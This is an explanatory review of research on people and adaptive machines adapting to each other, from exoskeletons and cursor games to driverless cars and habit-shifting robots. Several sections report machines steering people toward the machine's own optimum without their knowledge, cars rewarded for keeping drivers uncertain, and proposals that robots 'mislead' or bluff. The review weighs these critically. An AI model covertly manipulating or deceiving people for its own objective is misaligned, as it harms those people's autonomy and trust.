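How the settings varied also affected how people learned. In the group with continued tuning, the settings varied widely at first and then less and less, and this group learned faster than the one whose settings never changed. But the group whose tuning restarted every morning never became as skilled. Poggensee and Collins suggest that these people settled on a cautious way of walking that worked tolerably with every combination of settings but not well with any. Daily retraining of brain-signal decoders seems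 to do similar harm, since in both cases the machine changes before the person can build on what they learned the day before.

Some of the machine's settings also settle faster than others. In Poggensee and Collins's experiment, the timing of the force settled within about two rounds of tuning, but the best peak force was still rising after 20. They estimate that the peak force would have taken 106 rounds, or about 32 hours, to settle, though this goes far beyond their data. Timing also settled within one session in *Characterizing the relationship between peak assistance torque and metabolic cost reduction* (2022), a study of running with ankle exoskeletons.

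The likely reason is that the wearers were changing. At first, many found even the generic force too strong, but they were comfortable with it by the end. If the software had stopped adjusting the force after the first day, it would have kept one that suited beginners.

### What practice adds

Practice changes which settings a person can benefit from. A better algorithm could have found the right settings for those beginners sooner, but they would still have needed practice to use a stronger push.

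Practice also changes how people move. In Poggensee and Collins's experiment, wearers took less power from the generic exoskeleton settings as they gained skill, yet they saved more energy. Many exoskeleton researchers had assumed that wearers save more energy when the device delivers more mechanical power. The force followed the same pattern throughout, so the wearers must have changed how they moved their ankles. *Lower limb biomechanics of fully trained exoskeleton users* (2024) adds that trained wearers show less co-contraction, the tensing of opposing muscles at the same time.

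More power from the machine can still help. The tuned settings delivered about twice as much power as the generic ones, but saved only about a quarter more energy. An algorithm that only maximised power would not have accounted for most of what the wearers learned to do.

These skills can last. The people who had worn the soft hip suit saved 6.2% of their energy with it on their first day and 10.3% in their final training session. Five months later, they still saved 10.1%.

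Help from a machine can also hinder practice. *Joint coordination constraints using an upper limb exoskeleton impact novel skill acquisition* (2025) warns that guidance that assists people with a familiar movement may not help beginners learn a new one. It recommends leaving people room to explore early in training and adjusting the guidance to each person so that it doesn't make the task needlessly hard.

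All this makes short trials of new devices hard to interpret. *Short-Term Adaptations to Lifting and Gait Kinematics* (2025) points out that there is still no standard for how long people should practise before researchers measure an exoskeleton's benefit. A half-hour trial may favour the device that is easiest to learn over the one that would help most after a week. Poggensee and Collins suspect that some apparent design flaws reported in exoskeleton studies were really flaws in how users were trained.

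## If both keep adapting, where do they end up?

In the exoskeleton experiments, the software and the wearer shared the goal of lowering energy use. In other pairs, the robot and the person have different goals. For example, a delivery robot may be rewarded for speed, while the people in the corridor want it to keep out of their way. If both keep adjusting to each other, they can settle into a pattern that suits only one of them, or neither.

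If a single learner improves step by step and then stops changing, no small change would improve its results. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden point out in *The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics* that this guarantee fails when one learner's results depend on what another does, because each one's best choice changes whenever the other's does.

Some pairs never settle. In the tower-building task, for example, the robot and a competitive partner could keep switching colours indefinitely. *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality* (Chasnov, 2024) cites learning algorithms that cycle in this way.

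Pairs that settle into stable behavior may still do worse than they could. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, had people play a physical version of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by being selfish, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither is selfish than if both are. Two people playing together mostly ended up at the selfish outcome, while people who played both roles, one with each hand, found the cooperative one.

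### Actions, replies and rules

Game theory has names for several points where adaptation can stop. These points differ in what each party assumes about the other. The lunch robot can illustrate three of them.

The settled 12:30 lunch is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither party has a reason to change its action as long as the other keeps to its own.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one party leads, knowing how the follower will respond to each possible action and choosing with those responses in mind. Suppose the robot always serves lunch at the time the person ate the day before. A person who notices this can eat early on Monday, without being hungry, to get an early lunch on Tuesday.

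In a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a rule instead of an action, and the follower does the best they can under that rule. If the robot has to be back on its charger by one o'clock, it could heat the plate only if the person sits down by 12:15. They can still eat at any time, but the rule makes 12:15 the most attractive choice.

### A game with two costs

*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) uses an on-screen game in which each of these outcomes corresponds to a different cursor position, so the position shows which one the pair has reached. The person moves the cursor, whose position *h* runs from −1 at the left edge of the window to 1 at the right. The machine chooses a number *m*, which the person never sees. A bar shows the person's current cost, and the only instruction is to keep the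 bar as small as possible.

The two costs are:

Person's cost = *h*²/2 + 7*m*²/30 − *hm*/3 + 2*h*/15 − 22*m*/75 + 12/125

Machine's cost = *m*²/2 + *h*² − *hm*

With each outcome written as (person, machine), the person's cost is zero only at (0.1, 0.7) and the machine's only at (0, 0), so no outcome makes both costs zero.

Start with a machine that holds *m* fixed. To find the person's best position, take the derivative of their cost with respect to *h* and set it to zero:

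*h* − *m*/3 + 2/15 = 0, so *h* = *m*/3 − 2/15

Doing the same for the machine's cost with respect to *m* gives *m* − *h* = 0, so the machine's best reply is always to copy the person's position. Both conditions hold only at (−0.2, −0.2), which is the Nash equilibrium. The person's cost there is 0.144 and the machine's is 0.02.

Now suppose the machine always copies the person, so that *m* = *h*. Replacing *m* with *h* in the person's cost leaves 0.4*h*² − 0.16*h* + 0.096. The derivative is 0.8*h* − 0.16, which is zero at *h* = 0.2. The pair ends up at (0.2, 0.2), the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader. The person's cost falls to 0.08, while the machine's is still 0.02.

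Copying makes such a difference because it can turn a move that would raise a person's cost into one that lowers it. Suppose someone moves from −0.2 to −0.1. If the machine stays at −0.2, the person's cost rises from 0.144 to 0.149, so they go back. If the machine copies the move, their cost drops to 0.116 and they keep going.

The machine could also follow the person only part of the way, with a rule *m* = *Lh*. The part of the person's cost that is proportional to *h* is then (2/15 − 22*L*/75)*h*. With *L* = 5/11 this term is zero, because what the person loses by moving right equals what they gain from the machine moving with them. The remaining cost, about 0.397*h*² + 0.096, is smallest at *h* = 0. The machine is then also at 0, its ideal, so its cost is zero and the person's is 0.096. This is the reverse Stackelberg equilibrium with the machine as leader.

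If the person's costs are a landscape, with *h* running east and *m* running north, the machine's rule is a straight path across it. The person can walk anywhere on the path and stops at its lowest point, but the machine sets the path's angle and so determines where that point is.

| What the machine does | Outcome (person, machine) | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at −0.2 (Nash) | (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.144 | 0.02 |
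| Copies the person (Stackelberg, person leads) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Follows the rule *m* = (5/11)*h* (reverse Stackelberg, machine leads) | (0, 0) | 0.096 | 0 |
| Chooses whatever is best for the person | (0.1, 0.7) | 0 | 0.185 |

Whether the 5/11 rule harms the person depends on the comparison. Their cost is 20% higher than with a machine that copies them, but a third lower than with one that stays at −0.2. Both sides are better off than at the Nash equilibrium.

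### Where people went

Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments, each with a different group of 20 people recruited online. The screen looked the same in all three, and only how the machine adapted changed.

In the first experiment, the machine updated its action 60 times a second, each time moving a fixed fraction of the way towards the person's position. The researchers tested seven fractions, from 0 (the machine stayed at −0.2) to 1 (the machine copied the person instantly). Each person played two 40-second trials at each fraction. The software sometimes swapped left and right so that nobody could memorise the best spot.

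People settled around −0.2 with the fixed machine and around 0.2 with the instant copier, and neither value differed significantly from the prediction. At the speeds in between, they moved from −0.2 towards 0.2 as the machine got faster.

The machine's speed changed where the pair came to rest, which would not have happened if people had searched by working out the slope of their cost with the machine standing still. Chasnov and colleagues reproduced the shift in simulation by assuming that people try a small move and watch the bar while the machine makes many adjustments. With a fast machine, people see the combined result of their own move and the machine's response. That was enough to make them leaders, although nothing on the screen showed them what the machine was doing.

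In the second experiment, the machine also estimated how the person reacted to it. It started by copying the person. They played pairs of 20-second trials, and the machine added a small constant to *m* in the second trial of each pair. It divided the change in the person's position by the change in its own to estimate their reaction. The machine then switched to the rule that would be best for it if the person kept reacting that way, and repeated the process for ten rounds.

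This should lead to about (0.28, 0.37), where each side's expectation of the other's reactions is correct. Game theorists call this point a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. People's positions ended between 0.2 and 0.28, a little short of the prediction, though their reactions matched it. At the predicted point, the person's cost is about 0.06 and the machine's is about 0.04, twice the machine's cost when it simply copies.

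So an accurate estimate of the person's reactions left the machine worse off. Each round, it chose the best rule for the way the person had just reacted. Its model held those reactions fixed within the round, but the person reacted differently to the new rule.

The third machine avoided this mistake without modelling the person at all. It adapted the slope *L* of its rule, again in ten rounds of paired trials:

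1. It played the current rule for 20 seconds while the person settled, and recorded its own cost.
2. It played a rule with a slightly different slope and recorded its cost again.
3. It changed the slope in whichever direction had lowered its cost.

In the first round, for example, the slope is 1 and the machine's cost is 0.020. If the machine tries a slope of 1.1, a person who responds perfectly moves from 0.2 to about 0.23, and the machine's cost rises to 0.026. It therefore lowers the slope, to about 0.88 with the experiment's step size. The machine measures its cost after the person has settled, so the measurement includes their adjustment to the new rule.

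By the last round, people had moved from around 0.2 to near 0, and the machine's cost was close to its minimum. The method worked because people responded optimally, or nearly so, to what they saw; the machine could not have used the bar to lead someone who ignored it. The machine needed only their cursor position and its own cost, and never estimated their costs.

The results only partly fit the theory. The final positions and the machine's cost did not differ significantly from the machine's ideal, although the differences were close to significant (p between 0.06 and 0.07). The final slope still differed from 5/11, possibly because ten rounds were too few. The follow-up experiments strengthen the case for steering. In them, Chasnov and colleagues got people to the machine's ideal from a different starting rule, with several different targets for the machine, and with cost functions of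 a different mathematical form.

In the thesis, Chasnov writes that the third machine steered people "unknowingly". This is plausible because they could not see its actions, but the experiment did not test whether they knew. The few people who left comments after the third experiment called it interesting or said it took too long, and none mentioned being steered.

A person who understood the third machine could resist it. For example, they might react badly on purpose whenever the slope fell, so that the machine learned to keep it high. The machine could then learn to allow for that, and the two could keep countering each other indefinitely. Chasnov and colleagues saw no such escalation, perhaps because neither the person nor the machine had enough time or information.

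### The speed of the machine and the view of the person

*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first experiment with 30 people in each version. In the main version, the person moved a cursor in two dimensions, the machine chose two numbers, and a circle that grew and shrank replaced the bar. People again ended near the Nash equilibrium with a slow machine and near the Stackelberg equilibrium with a fast one.

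At a middle speed, they ended about halfway between the two. In this game, that is the machine's ideal, and the machine's cost was close to zero. A designer could therefore steer people by choosing how fast the machine adapts, without any clever rule. A designer who picks a speed for technical reasons may also steer people by accident.

Isa and colleagues also tested whether more information would help. Another 30 people saw a grid of 49 dots around the cursor, with lighter dots where their cost would be lower. On the whole, these people ended closer to the Nash equilibrium, which is worse for them. This is probably because the dots showed the cost of each position if the machine stayed where it was. A fast machine moves in response, so the dots are out of date as soon as the person moves.

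The sampling rate may be a second reason. The software recorded 24 samples a second with the dots and 60 with the circle. If the machine's updates slowed in the same proportion, it also adapted more slowly in real time, and that alone would push people towards the Nash equilibrium.

### A machine that looks for the person's optimum

The third machine used people's responses to advance its own objective. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) instead uses a similar method to find the combination of actions that is best for the person. The person and the machine share one objective, but only the person can see it, so the machine has to learn from what the person does.

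The machine keeps a guess about the best position for the person and the best action for itself. Each round has two trials:

1. The machine holds its action at its current guess. The person finds their best position, which becomes the new guess for *h*.
2. The machine links its action to the person's, so that it moves one unit for every unit they move away from the guess it held at the start of the round. The person can now pull the machine to where they want it. Wherever it ends up becomes the new guess for *m*.

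The second trial works because the person has no reason to pull when the guess is correct. If both parts of the guess are right, the person already has the best possible outcome. If the machine is in the wrong place, they will accept a slightly worse position for themselves to pull it somewhere better.

In the experiments, the cost was *h*²/2 + *m*²/2, so the best outcome was (0, 0), but the machine didn't have that information. Suppose its first guess is (0.25, 0.6). In the first trial, the person moves to *h* = 0. In the second, the machine follows the rule *m* = *h* − 0.25 + 0.6, and the person's cost is lowest at *h* = −0.175, so *m* = 0.175. The new guess is (0, 0.175). The error then halves every round, to 0.0875, then about 0.044, and after ten rounds it is below 0.001.

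Isa and colleagues tested this with 80 people, ten for each of eight starting guesses. The machine's estimate quickly approached the best outcome from every starting guess. It did the same in three other versions, with 20 people each, where the person, the machine or both had two-dimensional actions. The results closely followed a simulation of a person who always responds perfectly.

That agreement is less surprising given how the test was set up. People had to find the best position in practice trials at the start, middle and end of the experiment, and the software removed anyone who failed five times, so those who remained were good at the one thing the algorithm requires of them. The cost function was also easy. The person's best position didn't depend on where a stationary machine was, so the first trial was enough to find it. Isa and colleagues say that pilot experiments with the cost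 functions from the earlier games also converged, but they don't report the data.

The algorithm also assumes that the machine has no goal of its own. A manufacturer that wants a robot to finish quickly, or to sell something, would have to give up that aim for the algorithm to apply. A machine with its own goal and one without might feel much alike to the person, because both repeatedly change how they respond to the person's movements and observe what happens, though they use the results differently.

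### From a cursor to a robot

These experiments show that the outcomes game theory predicts can occur with real people, and that changing how the machine learns can determine which outcome occurs. But a cursor game leaves out much of what happens between a person and a robot.

The largest gap between the experiments and everyday life is in the costs. Researchers set them, and a bar or circle showed the person the result of every move within a fraction of a second. A person in a kitchen has no such display to weigh warm food against waiting. People may not know exactly what they prefer, and their preferences can change with practice. Exoskeleton wearers, for example, grew comfortable with a stronger push. Isa and colleagues add that if a person's true cost is unknown, researchers can't check whether the algorithm has found its minimum. They suggest testing the algorithm first on assisted walking,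 where researchers can measure the energy people use.

The short trials also matter, because ten rounds of two trials took only a few minutes on a screen. A robot that serves one lunch a day would need 20 days, and the person's appetite and timetable would have to stay the same throughout. More complicated movements also need more trials. The 2025 algorithm uses two trials a round when the person and machine have one dimension each. When they have two each, it uses five, one for every pairing of a human and a machine dimension plus one more. At that rate, a person moving a hand in three dimensions beside an arm with seven joints would need 22 trials a round.

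The closest test on a physical robot gets round this by making more assumptions. Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026), in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, had 30 people follow a moving target with one wrist strapped to a motorised device carrying a one-kilogram load. Unlike the machines above, this robot estimated the person's costs. It assumed that people trade off tracking errors against effort, worked out how much weight each person gave to errors, and calculated a Nash equilibrium for the next moments of the movement.

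In a group of 20 people, the estimates settled after about 20 seconds for a typical participant. About 74% of the variation in the estimates was between people rather than between one person's trials. The robot's designers could also change how the pair shared the work. When Hafs and colleagues made the robot put more weight on sparing the person effort, people pushed less and the robot pushed more, while positional accuracy hardly changed.

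This is some evidence that people control their movements in a game-like way, but it is not as compelling as Hafs and colleagues take it to be. The robot's software assumed a Nash equilibrium in order to estimate the costs, so a stable estimate doesn't show that the pair had reached one. Hafs and colleagues partly acknowledge this by calling the outcomes "apparent" Nash equilibria. A person who only corrected the errors they saw would also push less when the robot did more. The experiment does show that one setting in a physical robot can change how hard people work within minutes, without any instruction.

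Household robots learn more slowly than all these machines. In the cursor game, people did better when the machine responded quickly, because they could feel the effect of leading it. If a robot revises its rules overnight, people don't see how it responded to today's lunch until tomorrow, when other things have changed too. The Nest owner who limited himself to three temperature changes a day was trying to lead a slow learner like this, and he had to guess how it would respond.

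## Can a robot steer people on purpose, and does the effect last?

The cursor machine led people to its own optimum in only a few minutes on a screen. A driverless car, however, may meet the same commuters every morning, giving them time to learn how to get around it. Sagheb and colleagues have studied whether a robot can keep steering people as they learn.

They call a policy influential if the robot gains by changing what the person does. This definition does not depend on the person's own reward, so it covers both robots that help people and robots that gain at people's expense.

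Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, use one method both to help people and to compete with them. Their robot steers people toward situations in which those with different goals would act differently. For example, someone making pancakes and someone making muffins both start by mixing batter, so the robot can't tell them apart yet. If it helps finish the batter, the person soon has to reach for a frying pan or a muffin tin. In a cooking task, this method let the robot identify the dish sooner and give more useful help. In a game of hide-and-seek, it helped the robot catch the person faster, so the influence worked against the person.

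In Sagheb and colleagues' driving experiments, the robot car's reward conflicted with the human driver's. The car lost points in proportion to the driver's speed, plus another 10 for a collision, while participants earned points for getting further along the road. The car's reward included no speed limit, so it would do best if the driver stopped altogether, although the researchers describe its aim as keeping the driver to a safe speed.

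### Planning around the driver's reply

From 2016, Dorsa Sadigh and other roboticists developed cars that plan around a driver's predicted best response. Such a car chooses its next move in three steps:

1. For each manoeuvre it could make, it calculates which reply would earn the driver the most reward.
2. It calculates its own reward if the driver replies in that way.
3. It carries out the manoeuvre with the highest result.

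This is a Stackelberg game with the car as leader. The car behaves in ways nobody programmed directly, such as nudging into a busy lane so the driver behind makes room, or backing up at an intersection to encourage the other driver to go first.

The method depends on what the driver expects the car to do. Suppose a driver loses 10 points of progress by braking and 100 points in a collision. Braking is worthwhile if the driver puts the chance of a collision above 10%. The driver may do so when the car first noses into the lane. But if the car has pulled back in time every time before, the driver may put the chance at 2% and keep going, while the planner still predicts braking.

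Other researchers had robots learn a person's hidden strategy from repeated encounters. For instance, a robot arm playing air hockey learned how its blocks affected the opponent's next shot, then chose blocks that led to shots it could easily stop. The robot's model allows the person's strategy to change, but always by the same rule, such as "after a block on the left, shoot right". If the opponent notices the pattern and adopts a new rule, the robot has to start learning again. Sagheb and colleagues therefore classify both approaches as static human models.

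### Drivers stop giving way

In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) tested how long the best-response method keeps working. Each participant met a simulated autonomous car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Forty-five participants watched the start of each encounter online and chose whether to yield or pass. Ten others drove with a steering wheel and pedals.

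The online participants yielded significantly less often in the last encounter than in the first, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded to begin with, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. The ten in-person drivers got significantly further along the road by the end in all three settings, including the roundabout.

The in-person drivers had practised alone until they reached expert scores, so better control of the simulator probably doesn't explain the change. But everyone could see their score throughout, and the only penalty for a simulated crash was losing points. People on a real road may take longer to test whether a car will back off.

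### A model of a driver who learns

To remedy this, Sagheb and colleagues propose planning with the model described at the start, whose two hidden layers are the driver's current strategy and the slower-changing rules behind it.

One of their simulated drivers shows why the slower layer matters. This driver gives way at first, but becomes assertive if the car has merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters, and becomes cautious again after a crash. A best-response car keeps merging, which makes the driver assertive. A car that has learned the rule can merge less often and keep the driver cautious. Over 100 simulated encounters, the car with the two-layer model had fewer collisions and held the driver back more.

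Solving the full model takes a lot of computing, so the researchers used a shortcut in their first study of it with people. Eleven participants walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. The drone earned reward for flying forward quickly and lost it for collisions. It also earned a bonus for keeping people unsure whether it would give way, measured by Shannon entropy:

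H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the person assigns to the drone giving way. H is 1 when the person has no idea (*p* = 0.5) and falls to 0.47 when they are 90% sure. In practice, the bonus made the drone switch at random between giving way only when the person was very close and giving way from further off.

Each person met this drone 25 times and a best-response drone 25 times. The best-response drone, which always gave way at the same distance, spent significantly more time backing up. It also seemed to back up more as people got used to it, but this trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The comparison doesn't isolate unpredictability, because the unpredictable drone sometimes let people come closer before it gave way. A drone that always let people come closer might have backed up just as little.

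The second study used the full model. Twenty people drove alongside three versions of a simulated car, meeting each version 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One version planned around the driver's best response, another did the same with random noise added to its movements, and the third used the two-layer model. All three slowed people down at first, but only the third still did after 30 encounters. At the intersection, it also had fewer collisions than the other two.

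People found the third car harder to predict than the others and felt they changed their driving more in response. The drone had been rewarded for being unpredictable, but this car was not, so its unpredictability was a by-product of planning for a driver who learns. The random noise was less effective. It changed the details of each manoeuvre, but people could evidently still tell what the car was about to do.

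This is good evidence that a robot can extend its influence from a handful of encounters to a few dozen. However, each encounter in the driving study began as soon as the previous one ended. Someone who meets a car once a day has time to think about it and discuss it with other drivers.

### Is it acceptable to keep people guessing?

If people can predict a robot, they can plan around it, but they can also avoid its attempts to steer them. For example, a pedestrian who knows that a delivery robot always stops can cross safely in front of it, but can also block it for as long as they like.

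Sagheb and colleagues argue that robots influence people whether or not designers intend it. A car that always yields can teach drivers to push past, and one that keeps cutting in can make them more aggressive. The researchers therefore want robots to predict and regulate these effects. This is a strong argument for modelling how people adapt, but a weaker one for unpredictability, since a designer could use the same model to avoid making drivers aggressive without rewarding the car for slowing them down.

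The 2022 paper proposed that robots may "mislead" people, for example about whether a car is trying to avoid collisions. Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong write in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025) that critics could call such methods "a form of strategic dishonesty". Katherine Driggs-Campbell also co-wrote the 2022 paper. The objection is especially strong on public roads, where other people haven't agreed to take part and can't easily opt out. Nearby cyclists and pedestrians also rely on being able to tell what the car will do. In *Introducing Drivership* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo defines good driving by what society expects of people on the road.

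Four of the researchers behind the 2022 paper have since measured how much trust unpredictability costs. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, describe a car whose designers can set the balance. Leaving out some weights and smaller terms, the car tries to minimise:

β(1 − H)² + (1 − β)H²

H is again the driver's uncertainty about whether the car will yield. With β = 1 the car tries to keep the driver uncertain, and with β = 0 it tries to be transparent and accommodating. A third version switches between the two. It becomes unpredictable if fewer than 60% of its last five merges succeeded, or if it estimates that the driver has come to expect it to yield. Otherwise it is transparent.

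Thirty people drove against each version 20 times in a simulator, then rated it from 1 to 7. The median ratings were:

| Version of the car | Comfort | Unease | Trust in its safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Unpredictable | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Switching | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Drivers increasingly took advantage of the transparent car as the encounters went on. The switching car limited this about as well as the unpredictable one and earned significantly more trust. But its trust rating of 3 was still below the middle of the scale, and people felt as uneasy with it as with the unpredictable car. Mun and colleagues also ran the switching version on a real vehicle, where it got a human driver to yield over ten merges. This shows that the software runs fast enough, but it is little evidence of how drivers in general would respond.

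### Would a firm but predictable car work?

The transparent car in this study was also the one that gave way. Drivers may have exploited it because they could predict its behavior, or specifically because they predicted it would give way. Trams are very predictable, and drivers still give way to them, since a tram can't swerve or stop quickly.

Mun and colleagues tested a car that was both predictable and assertive, but only with simulated drivers. It restrained them no better than the accommodating car did, and the researchers conclude that predictability is what matters. However, they had programmed the simulated drivers to become cautious when unsure how the car would behave and aggressive after being sure for a while, whether or not they expected it to yield. The result therefore largely follows from the programming, and the study with people did not include a predictable, assertive car.

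Drivers may respond to firmness itself. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) found that people in a driving simulator drove significantly differently depending on whether an autonomous car yielded, refused to yield or responded to them. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), one participant called the automated cars aggressive and reported being more careful and letting them go ahead. Neither finding shows what would happen after dozens of encounters. Firmness also has a limit, because a safe car has to stop for someone who refuses to give way, and drivers can learn this.

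Peng and colleagues propose a different solution, in which the car publishes a rule for when it will signal. Suppose the car and a driver reach an intersection together, and the car goes first 20% of the time. In the researchers' model, a driver who pushes ahead gains 1 point if the car waits, but loses heavily, say 4 points, if it goes. A cautious driver loses 1 point for the missed opportunity if the car waits, and nothing if it goes. With these numbers, caution is the better choice only if the driver thinks the car has at least a one-in-three chance of going.

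Without a signal, the driver will always push ahead. If the car edges forward only when it is about to go, the driver will be cautious in 20% of encounters. But the car could announce that it will edge forward every time it is about to go and half the times it is about to wait. It would then edge forward in 60% of encounters and go in a third of those, which is just often enough to make caution worthwhile each time it edges forward, even though the driver knows the rule.

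This works only if drivers trust the signal. Peng and colleagues represent trust as a number from 0, for a driver who ignores the signal, to 1, for one who fully accounts for it. In this example, no signalling rule can persuade a driver whose trust is below about 0.17. At 0.5, the car can bluff only about 29% of the times it is about to wait, compared with half at full trust.

In simulation, the method eliminated collisions. It is more honest than hiding the car's intentions, because anyone can look up the odds of a bluff. But when drivers fully trust the car, two out of three signals in the example are bluffs, and few drivers would study a car's signalling policy. The model also assumes that the car knows how much each driver trusts it and that this trust stays the same, which seems unlikely after repeated bluffs.

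### Cutting in front of a driverless car

Evidence from real traffic suggests that people treat driverless cars differently. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, analysed lane changes recorded by Waymo's cars. The median gap was 7.58 metres in the 706 cases where a driver cut in front of the Waymo car, and 9.57 metres in the 3,172 cases where a driver cut in front of another human driver nearby. A difference remained when the researchers compared only cars travelling at similar speeds.

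Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may exploit the Waymo car because they know it won't speed up to close the gap, or may have sensibly concluded that a smaller gap is safe because the car brakes reliably. They see the higher speed of cars cutting in front of the Waymo as a sign of exploitation, but that speed also makes a short gap less dangerous, because a car that enters faster than the vehicle behind is pulling away from it. These cars were typically about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo, compared with 4 km/h in the other group. The most extreme gaps, under 5 metres, were also rarer in front of the Waymo car (9.1% against 14.4%).

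Waymo's cars also leave more room ahead than most drivers do, which may affect where people cut in. The recordings last only nine seconds each and don't follow drivers from one encounter to the next, so they can't show whether anyone had learned to cut in.

A field experiment cited in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) also supports the idea that drivers act on what they expect of driverless cars. People followed an automated car differently only when they could see that it was automated. The evidence on pedestrians is mixed. According to *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025), one study found that most people stepped out in front of an apparently driverless car without hesitation, but were more cautious if it drove aggressively. Another found no difference between driverless and ordinary cars.

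Some drivers admit that they take advantage of robotaxis. In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her*, the woman says she goes first at stop signs out of turn because she knows the Waymo will stop. A passenger interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) also noticed drivers taking advantage of the robotaxi, which drove very slowly after they cut in.

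Waymo has responded by making its cars more assertive. They used to let the other driver go first at a four-way stop but are now more likely to take their turn, the journalist Katherine Bindley explains in WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). In Bindley's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), the company's Chris Ludwick says that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that the cars had to be "confidently assertive" for Waymo to expand in San Francisco.

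The new driving style doesn't depend on being unpredictable, but it surprised some people who had learned the old one. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian in San Francisco, told Bindley that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared the front of the car. He correctly guessed that the company had changed the programming. Researchers could test whether drivers give way to a more assertive car by comparing the gaps they leave before and after such a change, then repeat the comparison months later to see whether the effect lasts.

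## How can a robot change habits that nobody meant it to change?

The influential cars in these experiments were meant to change how people drive. The lunch robot only has to arrive when the person is ready to eat, but it can also change when they eat.

Suppose the robot leaves the factory set to serve at 12:00, and its new owner is used to eating at 12:30. The person compromises and eats halfway between the two times, so the first meal is at 12:15. Each night, the robot moves its serving time 20% of the way towards the time the person ate, and the person's habit moves 10% of the way towards that time.

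Write *g* for the gap between the serving time and the habit. The meal falls in the middle, *g*/2 from each. In one day:

- the robot moves later by 20% of *g*/2, or 0.1*g*
- the habit moves earlier by 10% of *g*/2, or 0.05*g*

The gap therefore shrinks by 15% a day, with the robot moving twice as far as the person. Of the original 30 minutes, the robot moves 20 and the person moves 10, so both settle at 12:20, and the robot then predicts every meal perfectly.

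If the robot learns at 5% instead, it moves by only 0.025*g* a day, half as far as the habit. The person now covers 20 of the 30 minutes, and both settle at 12:10. In general, if the robot learns at rate *a* and the habit moves at rate *b*, the habit shifts by *b*/(*a* + *b*) of the original gap:

| Robot's learning rate | Both settle at | Shift in the habit | Final prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
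| 100% | 12:27 | 3 minutes | 0 |
| 20% | 12:20 | 10 minutes | 0 |
| 5% | 12:10 | 20 minutes | 0 |
| 0% | 12:00 | 30 minutes | 0 |

Even a robot that never learns becomes perfectly accurate, because the person does all the adjusting, so accuracy doesn't measure how far the habit has moved. Someone reading the log of mealtimes could even conclude the opposite of what happened. With the 20% robot, meals get later, from 12:15 to 12:20, so the robot appears to be adjusting to the person. Over the same period the habit moves ten minutes earlier, but the log doesn't show this because the robot records only meals.

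Designers have good reasons to slow a robot's learning, such as keeping it from overreacting to one odd day. But in this example, the slower the robot learns, the more the person changes.

The example assumes that the habit depends only on recent meals, but real people also get hungry at certain times and have appointments. If the habit also drifts 1% of the way back to 12:30 each day, the robot and the person both end up at 12:30, as long as the robot learns at all. With the 20% robot, though, the remaining shift halves only about every three and a half months.

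Theory from a different setting also links influence to slow learning. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) studied people who adjust their behaviour to get a better result from an algorithm. They proved that, under certain conditions, the side that updates much less often ends up leading. The faster side finishes responding before the slower side moves again, so the slower side can plan for that response. For example, if a spam filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead. Ride-sharing drivers have used this against a fast pricing algorithm by logging off together, waiting for fares to rise and logging back on.

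In that theory, people look for their own best option, whereas the lunch habit just drifts. A slow robot can therefore change a person's habits even when neither is trying to lead.

### Predictions that come true after the fact

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting could not work, because people who read a forecast change their behaviour. In 1954, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered that if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one public forecast will still come true after people react to it.

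In the lunch example, suppose first that the habit stays fixed at 12:30. If the robot serves at 12:00, the person eats at 12:15, and if it serves at 1:00, the person eats at 12:45. The serving time and the mealtime match only at 12:30. A robot that keeps learning will settle on that time, because moving its serving time by ten minutes moves the meal by only five.

*Performative Prediction* turned this idea into a theory of machine learning in 2020. A model is stable if it is the best fit for the data that people produce while it is in use. In a 2023 overview, also called *Performative Prediction*, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict them. They also explain when retraining leads to a single stable model. For a robot that predicts one number and minimises its squared error, any change in the prediction must cause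 a smaller change in the outcome.

This theory assumes that people respond only to the current model. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the response also depend on people's previous behaviour. In one of its examples, today's behaviour is a blend of yesterday's and a reaction to the latest model, much like the lunch habit.

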